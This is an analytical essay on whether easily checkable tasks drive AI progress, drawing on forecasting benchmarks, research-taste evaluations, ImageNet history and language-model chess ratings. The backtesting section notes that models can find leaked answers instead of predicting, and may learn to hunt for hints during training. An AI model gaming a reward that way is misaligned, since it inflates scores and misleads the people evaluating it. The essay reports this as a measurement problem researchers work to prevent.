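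The forecasting website Metaculus runs a cleaner test. Ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots answer the same new questions, and Metaculus hides the professionals' answers from the bots. A score of 0 means the teams did equally well. On a yes/no question, a score of −20 means the professionals gave the actual outcome about 1.22 times the probability the bots gave it.

| Season | Bot team's average score |
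|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The professionals' lead in the last two seasons is too small to be statistically significant, though four of the ten still beat every individual bot over the summer (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Unlike the ForecastBench scores, these results show no improvement for a year and then a very large one. Some of that pattern may be luck, since each season has only about a hundred shared questions.

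How forecasts are checked did not change during this time, but the systems became much better at research. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says he has changed his mind since arguing a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best forecasters. He now works with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters, and describes its system reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic and following Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. An AI can do in half an hour what would take him a week, so it can look up how often similar events have happened where a person would have to rely on judgment. Much of this skill applies to any research, and models could have acquired it from tasks that give much quicker feedback than forecasting provides.

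AI forecasters still have blind spots. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) notes that this summer top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI has since solved at least one, which gives that forecast a Brier score of 0.90. Forecasters have underestimated AI every year, so the bad score is probably not just bad luck.

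### Practising on the past

Developers can train a forecaster on recent news instead of waiting for future events, because a language model knows little about what happened after its training data ends. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) turned about 248,000 news articles into 52,183 forecasting questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. They avoided yes/no questions because a model with bad reasoning still gets those right half the time, which makes the reward noisy. After RL on these questions, a model with 8 billion parameters matched much larger commercial models.

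One event can also provide several rounds of practice. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, trained a model to search the news and forecast each event on several dates beforehand, then scored every forecast against the same outcome. This turned 1,028 events into 3,965 tasks. On new questions with several possible answers, the model's Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626, compared with 0.771 for giving every answer the same probability. These scores are higher than ForecastBench's because they add up the errors for all the answers. Training on several dates worked better than training on one, though four forecasts of the same event are less informative than forecasts of four events, because a fluke outcome makes all four scores misleading.

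The main danger is that the model finds the answer instead of predicting it. Limiting a search engine to pages from before the event doesn't prevent this, because websites update old pages. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) checked Google's date filter on 393 past questions and found that for 41% of them, at least one page revealed the answer. A model's Brier score was 0.24 with pages that didn't leak the answer and 0.10 with pages that leaked it heavily, a much bigger difference than the one between ordinary models and superforecasters.

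Some leaks are harder to spot. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search for "jan 6", limited to results from before 2020, that returned an article explaining how the Electoral College works. The article contained no information from after the cutoff, but it was relevant only because of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) warns that a model may also have read about the outcome in training if the question was settled before its training data ended.

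Leaked answers can harm training as well as tests. Chandak and colleagues used fixed monthly copies of the news instead of a search engine and rewrote questions that hinted at their answers. When they left out the rewriting, training made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because the model learned to look for hints. *FutureWorld* (2026) avoids the problem by training on live questions as the answers come in, and forecasts generally improved over eight days of training.

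These methods shorten the wait only for short-range forecasts. Ye and colleagues started from a model released in July 2025. In December 2026, it can be trained on questions that take up to about 16 months to settle, without the risk that its original training data contained the answers. Ten-year forecasts would need a model trained on nothing from the last ten years, which would exclude most of the text that makes today's models capable.

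### Decisions that happen once

The outcome is a fair check on a forecast, because the forecaster does not usually affect the event. Checking a strategic decision also requires knowing what would have happened under the alternative. If a company raises its prices and its profits fall, the price rise may still have been right, because profits might have fallen further without it.

Simulated businesses avoid this problem because a researcher can run them again with a different decision. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), an AI agent runs a vending machine. It emails suppliers, researches products, tracks its money, and instructs a second agent to restock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. The best models of early 2025 made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that failed, for example because it misread a delivery schedule or forgot its orders. Later versions cover a full simulated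 year and include suppliers who try to take advantage of the agent. *AutoVend* (2026) lists newer simulations of online shops and a supermarket, most of which score an agent by how much money it ends up with.

Profit in a simulation is an exact score, but it only measures how well an agent deals with simulated customers and suppliers. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) points out that in Vending-Bench a language model writes the suppliers' replies, so the same decisions can lead to different results. Fixed rules make runs repeatable but leave out much of what makes real suppliers difficult. These benchmarks are good at showing whether an agent can stay organised for a year, but they can't show whether its pricing would work in a real shop.

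In 2025, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small, real shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because Claude sold items below cost and agreed to discounts. There was no human-run shop to compare it with, and current models are much more capable.

In a randomised trial, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave some of 640 small-business owners in Kenya a GPT-4-based adviser they could consult over WhatsApp. On average, the adviser made no difference to business performance. Owners who had been doing well before the trial did about 15% better with it, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. The researchers could measure the average effect of having the adviser, but they couldn't tell whether any particular piece of advice was good.

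Asking experts to rate advice is much quicker. In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested GPT-4 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks such as proposing a new kind of shoe, graders rated the work of consultants who used AI about 40% higher. On a business case with a known right answer, those who used AI were 19 percentage points less likely to find it. Nobody made the shoes, so the ratings measured how good the proposals looked to the graders. The business case shows that AI could make consultants' conclusions worse even though it raised ratings on other tasks.

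### Which obstacle matters most

AI has matched superforecasters on questions that take weeks or months to settle. The delay matters less than one might expect because many past questions already have known answers, and because research skills learned on other tasks carry over. Noise makes each answer less useful, but developers can compensate by using more questions. In Diplomacy, the obstacle is a shortage of data, specifically from practice with people.

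For business and policy decisions, the missing counterfactual is probably the worst obstacle, because waiting longer or collecting more records won't supply it. Alexander uses the example of whether the economy will do badly if the Democrats win an election. They may win because the economy is already bad, so a forecaster could correctly predict what follows their victory without knowing whether electing them does any harm. Training a model on many such cases could teach it to mistake correlation for causation. There is some evidence that AI finds conditional questions harder even when they don't ask about causes. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on "if" questions than on ordinary ones.

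For small decisions that many people face, a trial can show what would have happened under a different choice, but it may need many participants if outcomes also vary for other reasons. Suppose an adviser raises a firm's profit by 5%, and profits vary by 50% from firm to firm for other reasons. A trial would need about 1,600 firms with the adviser and 1,600 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A central bank can't test an interest rate decision this way because there aren't thousands of similar countries to compare.

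The institute is now testing AI on *Freeciv*, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to measure that decision's true effect, then compare it with the AI's forecast. Alexander admits that the real world is harder to predict, but the game may still show how much less accurate an AI is when it forecasts the effect of a decision rather than what will happen.

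## Open-ended research

Researchers decide which experiments are worth running and carry them out. Success at a defined experiment is often quick to check. If the goal is a faster program, for instance, a computer can time the program. It is much harder to check whether someone chose a good question, planned the right experiments or trusted the right results. Researchers call skill at these choices research taste.

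Researchers can wait a very long time to learn whether a question was a good one. In a June 2026 interview, Patel and Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, discussed conceptual breakthroughs whose value took up to a century to become clear. If a developer had to wait two years for each reward, 100 successive rounds of RL would take 200 years, however many projects ran in parallel. As with business strategy, nobody learns what the rejected projects would have produced.

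### Carrying out a defined experiment

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports the company's own measurements of both kinds of work. It also cites CORE-Bench, a public benchmark in which an AI receives the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. The published results serve as an answer key. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly reached the maximum score fifteen months later.

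Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same program for training a small AI model and asks Claude to make it run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude can rewrite the code, time it and try again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

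This task has every property Wei wants, including a continuous reward, and progress on it was extremely fast. But the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so it doesn't mean Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast.

### Choosing the next step

To measure judgement, Anthropic looked at sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments where the researcher took a detour that delayed the work. It then showed various Claude models the session up to each detour and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better.

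Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. By April 2026, Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time. With 129 moments, the improvement of 13 percentage points is about twice its standard error if we treat the two results as independent.

Anthropic deliberately picked moments when its researchers had chosen badly, so these percentages don't show that Claude has better judgement than they do. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher's next step had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If researchers chose well three times out of four, a model that won 64% of the comparisons at weak moments and 20% at strong ones would win about 31% overall. The second test also shows that the judge did not simply favour AI answers, although a Claude judge may still share some of the other models'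 blind spots.

The 17-fold improvement in execution can't be compared directly with the one-quarter improvement in judgement, because the first is a speedup and the second is a change in win rate. A speedup has no fixed upper limit, and separate improvements multiply, so five changes that each double a program's speed make it 32 times as fast. A win rate can't exceed 100%, and it records only which suggestion was better, so a slightly better step counts as much as a brilliant one. Judgement may have improved more slowly than execution, but we can't tell from these figures.

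### Research with a fixed score

Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents a whole research project on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic studies this partly because people may one day have to supervise AI that is smarter than they are.

The project's score started from a floor, the performance of the weak supervisor, and ran up to a ceiling, the performance of the strong model when trained on correct answers. The researchers measured

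share of gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor were 60% accuracy and the ceiling 80%, for example, a result of 70% would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the actual gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other.

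The agents therefore did much more than follow instructions. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring method, so the agents could tell whether each idea had worked. The agents also worked far more hours than the two researchers, if the researchers worked normal weeks. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which suggests that the quick score imperfectly measured what the company ultimately wanted.

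A later project used the same approach on problems that already had scores. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and excessive flattery. The best methods significantly reduced all ten on public benchmarks. The researchers acknowledge that it is much harder to measure whether such automation speeds up overall progress towards safe AI.

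### What happens without the score

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how models perform on eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model, when the score is hidden. The model being tested decides which experiments to run and interprets the results. A separate AI writes all the code, so that programming skill isn't mistaken for research taste. Each run gets 40 hours on one GPU.

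Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. They used a multiplier to measure how efficiently a model used its computing time. If a model took 20 hours to reach a score that the expert reached in 40, its multiplier was 2.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' multipliers had doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But their final scores, relative to the expert's, doubled only every 14.6 months, without accelerating. Both trends can be true because later hours of work often bring smaller gains. If an expert spends the last 20 hours on a tiny improvement, a slightly better researcher may reach the same score in half the time. So how fast research taste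 appears to be improving depends heavily on the measure.

These tasks are designed to be easy to check, and scoring an attempt usually takes less than ten minutes. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also ran a version in which they withheld the scoring formula and all scores from the model.

| Multiplier on the same four tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 5.0 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
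| Scores visible | 0.14 | 1.12 | 8-fold |
| Scores hidden | 0.057 | 0.54 | 9.5-fold |

Hiding the scores cut each model's multiplier by at least half, but the newer model's advantage over the older one stayed about the same. A quick check made the models better researchers, though there is no sign that it made them improve faster from one model to the next. This is some of the best evidence for treating performance and pace of improvement separately, but it is weak because neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison also put the models with hidden scores at a disadvantage, since the human experts could see theirs.

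The models partly compensated by building their own checks. Opus 5.0 often built a test set from public data to match its prediction of the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its own training data, and scores on that data often predicted the hidden score poorly. Building good checks is therefore a skill AI can improve at, much as it learned to grade mathematical proofs.

The models had other weaknesses in judgement. The strongest human experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to measure this variation. Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI examine 540 of the models' chosen solutions for original ideas. Many combined or modified known methods, but none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the human experts' solutions did either, so the tasks may not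 have needed one.

### Choosing a question

TasteVal gives every researcher a question, so it can't measure whether AI chooses good ones. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports a small social science comparison built around the published work of a leading political scientist. It found that the newest models designed better studies than the published ones but mostly failed to choose better questions.

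One way to test the choice of questions is to ask experts, but experts disagree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by Claude. When the researchers worked alone, they agreed on which of two proposals was better about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Some disagreed about whether a method would work, and others had misread a proposal. After discussions in pairs, agreement among those who felt confident rose to 68%.

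Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs with a clear difference in scores. They estimated that researchers agreed 77% of the time on these pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices on 60%. Most models scored close to chance, including some of the best at general tasks. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the test can show that models trail researchers but is too small to track gradual progress.

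Expert opinions are also only predictions about which research will succeed. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead compared AI proposals with papers that researchers went on to publish. AI agents with access to a library of papers published through 2025 wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of computer science. The researchers' papers were in the same areas and came out between January and August 2026.

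Researchers in the same field often have similar ideas, so Zhong and colleagues first measured how much the human papers overlapped with one another. On average, the AI proposals overlapped with the human papers only 18% as much. The agents often found the same problems as the human researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. Writing up to 17 times as many proposals helped little.

A proposal that nobody has pursued could still be a good one. To test this, Zhong and colleagues had experts compare AI proposals with human papers without knowing which were which. Relative to the human papers, the experts rated the AI proposals lowest on their chance of success. Proposals that matched no human paper did worst, so most of these were probably weaker ideas rather than missed opportunities. But the study tested mostly smaller models, and the best current models may do better. *Measuring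 the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) also found that AI ideas cover a much narrower range than human ones.

Past decisions can be used to train models as well as to test them. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, published in March 2026, describes training models on large numbers of the scientific community's past reactions so that they recognise and propose ideas with more impact. Developers don't have to wait for new results, much as they can train forecasters on old news. But training on a field's reactions rewards ideas that became popular, and a popular idea may turn out to be wrong.

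### When the attempts are too poor to check

A task can look impossible to check because every attempt at it is bad. This happened in an August 2026 test in which twelve models tried to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper on making AI safer through debate. In the experiment, a small neural network acted as the judge and had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Two players took turns revealing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. A correct program had to train the judge and search for good moves for the players.

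GPT-3 began the program but soon went wrong. GPT-4 got both the judge and the game wrong, and GPT-4 Turbo left empty placeholders for the hardest parts. OpenAI's o1 was the first to build a real search and debate, in one of its three attempts. Programs by o3 and GPT-4.1 looked mostly correct but had subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the dishonest player help the honest one. GPT-5 and its successors succeeded in most of their attempts, and GPT-5.6 in all three.

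A pass/fail score hid most of this progress, and it can also hide progress in tests of research taste. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, present METR's latest tests of skills used in AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one test, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The models may have been getting closer to a useful design, but a count of useful designs would stay at zero until a model produced one.

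A serious objection to verifier's law is that the law will always seem right if we call a task hard to check whenever AI does badly at it and easy to check once AI improves.

The objection applies to some research more than others. The debate experiment already had a published description, so someone could have written its 14 scoring requirements in 2018. The models lacked the skill to satisfy them, like a beginner who never wins a game. Better models can fix that problem, but they can't by themselves shorten a ten-year wait to learn whether a research direction was worthwhile. The safety researchers also disagreed about proposals that were good enough to discuss in detail.

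### Will AI research follow mathematics?

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suggested why AI's judgement improves more slowly than its ability to carry out tasks. He suspects that judgement comes mostly from initial training on large amounts of data, or from RL in the relevant field, and does not carry over well between fields. He estimates that progress in initial training is two to three times slower than AI progress overall.

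Greenblatt also thinks that little AI research is both easy and cheap to check. Many experiments cost a lot to run, and others need good judgement to design or interpret. Developers normally can't give a model huge amounts of computing power for every practice attempt. He therefore expected AI to need at least several more years, at the current rate of progress, to match the best researchers at deciding how to use expensive resources.

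In November, Patel's *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) took a much more optimistic view of AI's research abilities. Patel had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade. He now thinks AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly a couple of months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel's main reason is AI's rapid progress in mathematics. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that AI can prove theorems but has shown very little ability to ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Problem without that ability. He argues that this weakness matters even less in AI research, because companies care mainly about whether a new method produces better models. They can profit from a method that nobody fully understands, whereas mathematicians want to understand why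 a theorem is true.

On this view, AI can speed up research by testing many combinations of known ideas and keeping the ones that work, without having to think of entirely new questions. Patel points out that many researchers knew the main idea behind the transformer, the design used in today's language models, before its publication in 2017. Anthropic similarly argues that most AI progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it.

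Greenblatt agrees with part of this. He thinks very fast engineers with mediocre taste could speed up AI research a lot, because much of the progress comes from fairly unexciting work. In his own safety projects, he often made up for AI's poor judgement by having it work more thoroughly, even on things of little value. The disagreement is mostly about how far large amounts of easily produced work can replace good choices.

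If AI doesn't help choose research directions, the time spent on those choices limits how much it can speed up research. Suppose the choices take 10% of researchers' time and AI makes everything else ten times as fast. The same work then takes 19% of the original time, so research moves about five times as fast. Even if everything else became instant, research would be at most ten times as fast.

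The *TasteVal* results support Patel's view to some extent. Greenblatt had treated matching top experts' taste as nearly the same thing as using resources more efficiently than they do. On the TasteVal tasks, the best model used computing power more efficiently than the experts within months of his forecast. But each task needed only one GPU and had a fast, reliable score. A company can't cheaply test whether a training method that works on a small model will also work on its largest one. The weak-to-strong project shows the risk, since its agents nearly reached the maximum score with a method that did not transfer cleanly.

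Patel also cites METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The assessment is good evidence that AI already speeds up AI research, but much of it measures progress on tasks with clear answers, so it is weak evidence of how soon AI will choose research directions well.

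Mathematics offers weaker support for Patel's forecast about every other field. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automated AI researchers would improve only what they can measure. Programmers have left an enormous record of their work, but there is no similar record of people negotiating a ceasefire or raising money for a company. Reed thinks AI will have to practise such tasks in the real world, where the results depend on people whose reactions nobody can simulate accurately.

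A likely reply is that AI researchers could invent a better way for models to learn on the job, so that the models would need much less practice. Reed doubts that the researchers could tell which methods were best without testing them on real problems. If he is right, AI research could speed up greatly while AI's progress in other fields still had to wait for results from outside the laboratory.

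## Image recognition, chess in language models and researchers' attention

Easy checking could speed up progress indirectly, by drawing researchers to tasks they can score. Image recognition and chess can both be scored quickly and automatically, but an image recognition contest became one of the busiest in AI during the 2010s, while the companies that build language models seem to have put little work into chess.

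### ImageNet

In 2007 the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began building ImageNet, a collection of photographs labelled with the objects in them. Li first considered paying students to find and sort the pictures, but calculated that this would take about 90 years. Her team instead gathered candidate pictures from search engines and paid online workers to check them. A worker might see a page of search results for "Burmese cat" and mark the ones that actually showed one. By 2010 about 49,000 workers had labelled more than 14 million pictures.

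That year Li's group and its partners started a yearly contest with 1,000 categories and 1.2 million training pictures. The organisers withheld the labels of at least 100,000 test pictures. A program made five guesses for each picture, because a picture could show several things, such as a dog on a sofa, but had only one official label. The program's top-5 error was the share of pictures for which all five guesses were wrong.

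| Year | Best system | Top-5 error, using only the contest's training pictures | Entries that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC-UIUC | 28.2% | 35 |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% | 15 |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 29 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 81 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 123 |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.6% | 157 |

In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto made the breakthrough with AlexNet, a convolutional neural network, which slides small filters across a picture. The first filters respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later layers combine these into textures, parts and whole objects. With some extra training pictures, AlexNet's error rate fell to 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Three years later, the best system made fewer errors than Andrej Karpathy, who had tested himself on 1,500 of the pictures and got 5.1% wrong.

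### Labels, processors and the contest

The contests of 2010 and 2011 had similar labelled pictures and the same kind of scoring, but the lowest error rate fell by only 2.4 percentage points from one year to the next. Convolutional networks weren't new either, since Yann LeCun had used them to read handwritten digits in 1989.

Graphics processors made it practical to train a much larger network. Training AlexNet took five to six days on two processors made for video games, with about 90 passes through the training pictures. On hardware 20 times slower, one run would have taken about four months, and researchers need many runs to get a design right. Fast processors could also produce good results without ImageNet. In 2011 Dan Cireșan and colleagues trained convolutional networks on graphics processors to recognise German traffic signs, and the networks made fewer mistakes than people. The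 task involved only 43 kinds of sign, so tens of thousands of pictures were enough.

AlexNet needed far more pictures because it had 60 million adjustable numbers. Even with 1.2 million pictures, it tended to memorise them until its designers added shifted and mirrored copies. The labels could also help beyond ImageNet, as an older contest called PASCAL shows. It had offered hidden test pictures and automatic scores since 2005, but only thousands of training pictures. In 2013 Ross Girshick and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet, adapted it to PASCAL, and beat the previous best score for locating objects by more than 30% in relative terms. PASCAL's scoring had not changed, but the network design was also new to the contest, so the labels don't account for all of the improvement.

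In 2021 OpenAI trained a model called CLIP on 400 million pictures and the text that appeared with them on the internet. Nobody had paid workers to check whether all that text described the pictures correctly. CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of a well-known 2015 network without using any of the contest's 1.28 million training examples. The researchers needed the contest's labels only to measure that accuracy.

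The contest mattered mostly because of its effect on researchers. Entries fell from 35 to 15 in the second year even though scoring was just as easy, so that ease alone did not hold their attention. AlexNet later took a lead on the hidden labels that was too large for its rivals to dismiss. In 2013, the year after AlexNet, entries nearly tripled, and the vast majority used deep convolutional networks.

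The progress in image recognition was real, even though researchers competed on the same pictures for years and might have learned to beat the test rather than to recognise objects. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test pictures by closely following the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, so the exact scores depended on which pictures the organisers had picked, but the models that had done best on the old pictures generally did best on the new ones too.

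### From speech recognition to Donoho's argument

Contests of this kind grew out of US government research on speech recognition. In 1969 John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, complained that most people in the field behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". They built impressive demonstrations, but nobody could tell whether one system was better than another.

In the mid-1980s Charles Wayne, a programme manager at the US defence research agency DARPA, found a way to fund the field that could survive this criticism. Every team received the same recordings and transcripts for training. The National Bureau of Standards, now called NIST, then tested their systems on recordings that the teams had not seen. The main score was the word error rate:

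word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words actually spoken

If someone says "move the ship to the north" and the system writes "move a ship to north", it has one wrong word and one missing word out of six, for an error rate of 33%.

The linguist Mark Liberman recalls that some researchers disliked being told what to do and being tested repeatedly. But DARPA could see what it was paying for, and researchers could score an idea themselves within hours. They also learned how the best systems worked at the programme's workshops. Error rates then fell steadily for years.

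The statistician David Donoho calls this arrangement the common task framework. In *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), he says it consists of a public training set, competitors working on the same prediction task, and a referee who scores their entries on hidden data. He considers it the main reason for machine learning's success in practice.

Donoho went further in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2024), arguing that a field speeds up when its researchers share data, share code and compete on a common score. A newcomer can then download the best existing method, run it the same day, change one part and see whether the score improves. If repeating someone else's work takes a month, a researcher can build on at most 12 results a year, but the limit rises to hundreds if it takes a day.

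Donoho's explanation differs from verifier's law because the score helps *researchers* learn, whether or not the model uses it in training. It fits image recognition well, since AlexNet's developers released their code and other teams quickly built on it. But shared data and a trusted score are not always enough, as the long stall in protein structure prediction shows. Language models fit the part about sharing less well, because they have recently improved extremely fast even though the leading companies keep most of their training data and code secret. Donoho could reply that each company is now large enough to share code and scores among its own staff, but that is a weaker claim than one about open science.

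### The chess puzzle

If easy checking drives progress, chess should suit language models. A developer can see who won a game and can use a chess engine to grade any move. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) shows how little effort this takes. Its program plays simulated games and finds a position with one clearly best move about once every five games. In December 2025, the best language model still solved less than 40% of the puzzles. Two of the five human players who tried a sample of 20 solved 75%.

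In November 2024 the blogger Dynomight played 13 language models against the chess engine Stockfish on its lowest setting. According to *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess by dynomight*, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an OpenAI model from 2023, did far better than any of the others. Dynomight considered four explanations:

- Large models learn chess from text, but training them to be chat assistants destroys the skill.
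- OpenAI trained the older model on more chess games.
- Some network designs suit chess better than others.
- Different kinds of training data compete with one another.

There is good evidence that OpenAI used chess games in training. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, quotes an OpenAI paper reporting that GPT-4's training data included games by players rated 1800 or higher, a strong amateur level. *OpenAI seems to train on >1% chess* reports that when davinci-002, another OpenAI model, was given no prompt, 4% of the documents it wrote were chess games. Chess probably made up a smaller share of the training text, because a game record is much shorter than a typical document.

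But extra games can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 had seen them too and still played badly. The chat format seems to have hidden some of the later models' skill. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct continues whatever text it receives, so it can treat a list of moves as an unfinished game record and add the next move, while a chat model has to answer a request. Willison reports that Dynomight got GPT-4o to play almost as well as GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct by giving it three examples and having it repeat all the previous moves before choosing the next one.

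### Karpathy's refinement

Karpathy's explanation of jagged capability changed between his November 2025 essay and his talk the following spring, and chess was one of his reasons. Chess play improved a lot from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and some people took this as a sign of general progress. Karpathy thinks it improved mainly because someone at OpenAI decided to add a large amount of chess data. He concludes that users are "slightly at the mercy" of what the companies put into training.

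The published evidence supports only part of this account. On a hobbyist's leaderboard, GPT-4 is rated about 250 points above the June 2023 chat version of GPT-3.5, but more than 1,600 points below GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of the same model trained with and without the chess games, which would be needed to measure their effect.

Karpathy also posted a summary of the talk, written by an AI, that turns the idea into a rough formula:

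capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value

This list of causes is useful, but it doesn't work well as a formula. Economic value presumably matters because it attracts training attention, so the formula counts the same effect twice. Multiplying the factors also implies that a task with no verifier can't have a spike, but language models wrote fluent prose long before anyone had a good way to grade it.

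His best example of a checkable task that models got wrong comes from outside chess. As of spring 2026, leading models could rewrite a 100,000-line program, but when he asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, they told him to walk. That answer is easy to check, because the car has to be there to be washed. Companies had little reason to build training tasks around questions like this.

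### Chess results in 2025 and 2026

Reasoning models were the first chat models to play noticeably better. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had 44 models play 30 games each against an opponent that chose its moves at random. The models could ask for the current board and a list of legal moves. Reasoning models won 45.4% of their games on average, and the others won 0.7%. GPT-4o drew 27 of its 30 games because it rarely checkmated even a random player. OpenAI's o3 won every game against the random player on its medium setting. On its low setting, it played a chess engine and reached a rating of about 758, far below a human master.

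Checking a chess game was equally easy for both groups, so the difference came from the models. The companies haven't said whether their RL included chess. If it didn't, practice on other checkable problems must have improved the models' chess indirectly.

The hobbyist's leaderboard, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, covers a longer period. It gives each model the position and the earlier moves, and a model loses if it makes two illegal moves in a row. The table lists OpenAI models in order of release, at the "high" reasoning setting where there is a choice.

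| Model | Released | Rating | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 6 | 204 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | September 2023 | 1643 | 118 |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 version | −53 | 211 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1334 | 27 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 1430 | 39 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 1072 | 62 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 378 | 38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 1587 | 23 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 1996 | 61 |

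A player who moves at random has a fixed rating of 400 on this scale, well above GPT-4's. The random player always makes legal moves, while only 86.9% of GPT-4's first tries were legal. If its second tries were no better, GPT-4 would lose about half its games through illegal moves within 40 moves.

OpenAI took three years to release a model with a higher chess rating than GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. The ratings also fell sharply from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, while AI was improving quickly at programming and mathematics. If easy checking were enough for steady progress, chess should have improved as well.

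The size of that fall is doubtful, however, because ratings depend heavily on how a test presents the game. *ChessBench* (2026), a short AI-written report on another leaderboard, rates GPT-5.5 at 1119, slightly above GPT-5.4 at 1029. It rates Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1149, while the hobbyist's leaderboard rates it above 2000. The two leaderboards use different scales, but they also rank the two OpenAI models in opposite order.

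Google's models have improved more at chess than OpenAI's, and Google has shown more interest in the game. In 2025 Google DeepMind helped Kaggle launch Game Arena, a public site where language models play games against each other, starting with chess. *OpenAI's o3 Crushes Grok 4 In Final* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro came third in the site's exhibition tournament. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that two Gemini 3 models led the site's chess rankings by February 2026. On the hobbyist's leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 Pro is rated 345, and Gemini 3 Pro, released five months later, is rated 1963 on its high setting. Gemini 4 models now hold several of the top places, although some of their ratings are based on about a dozen games or fewer.

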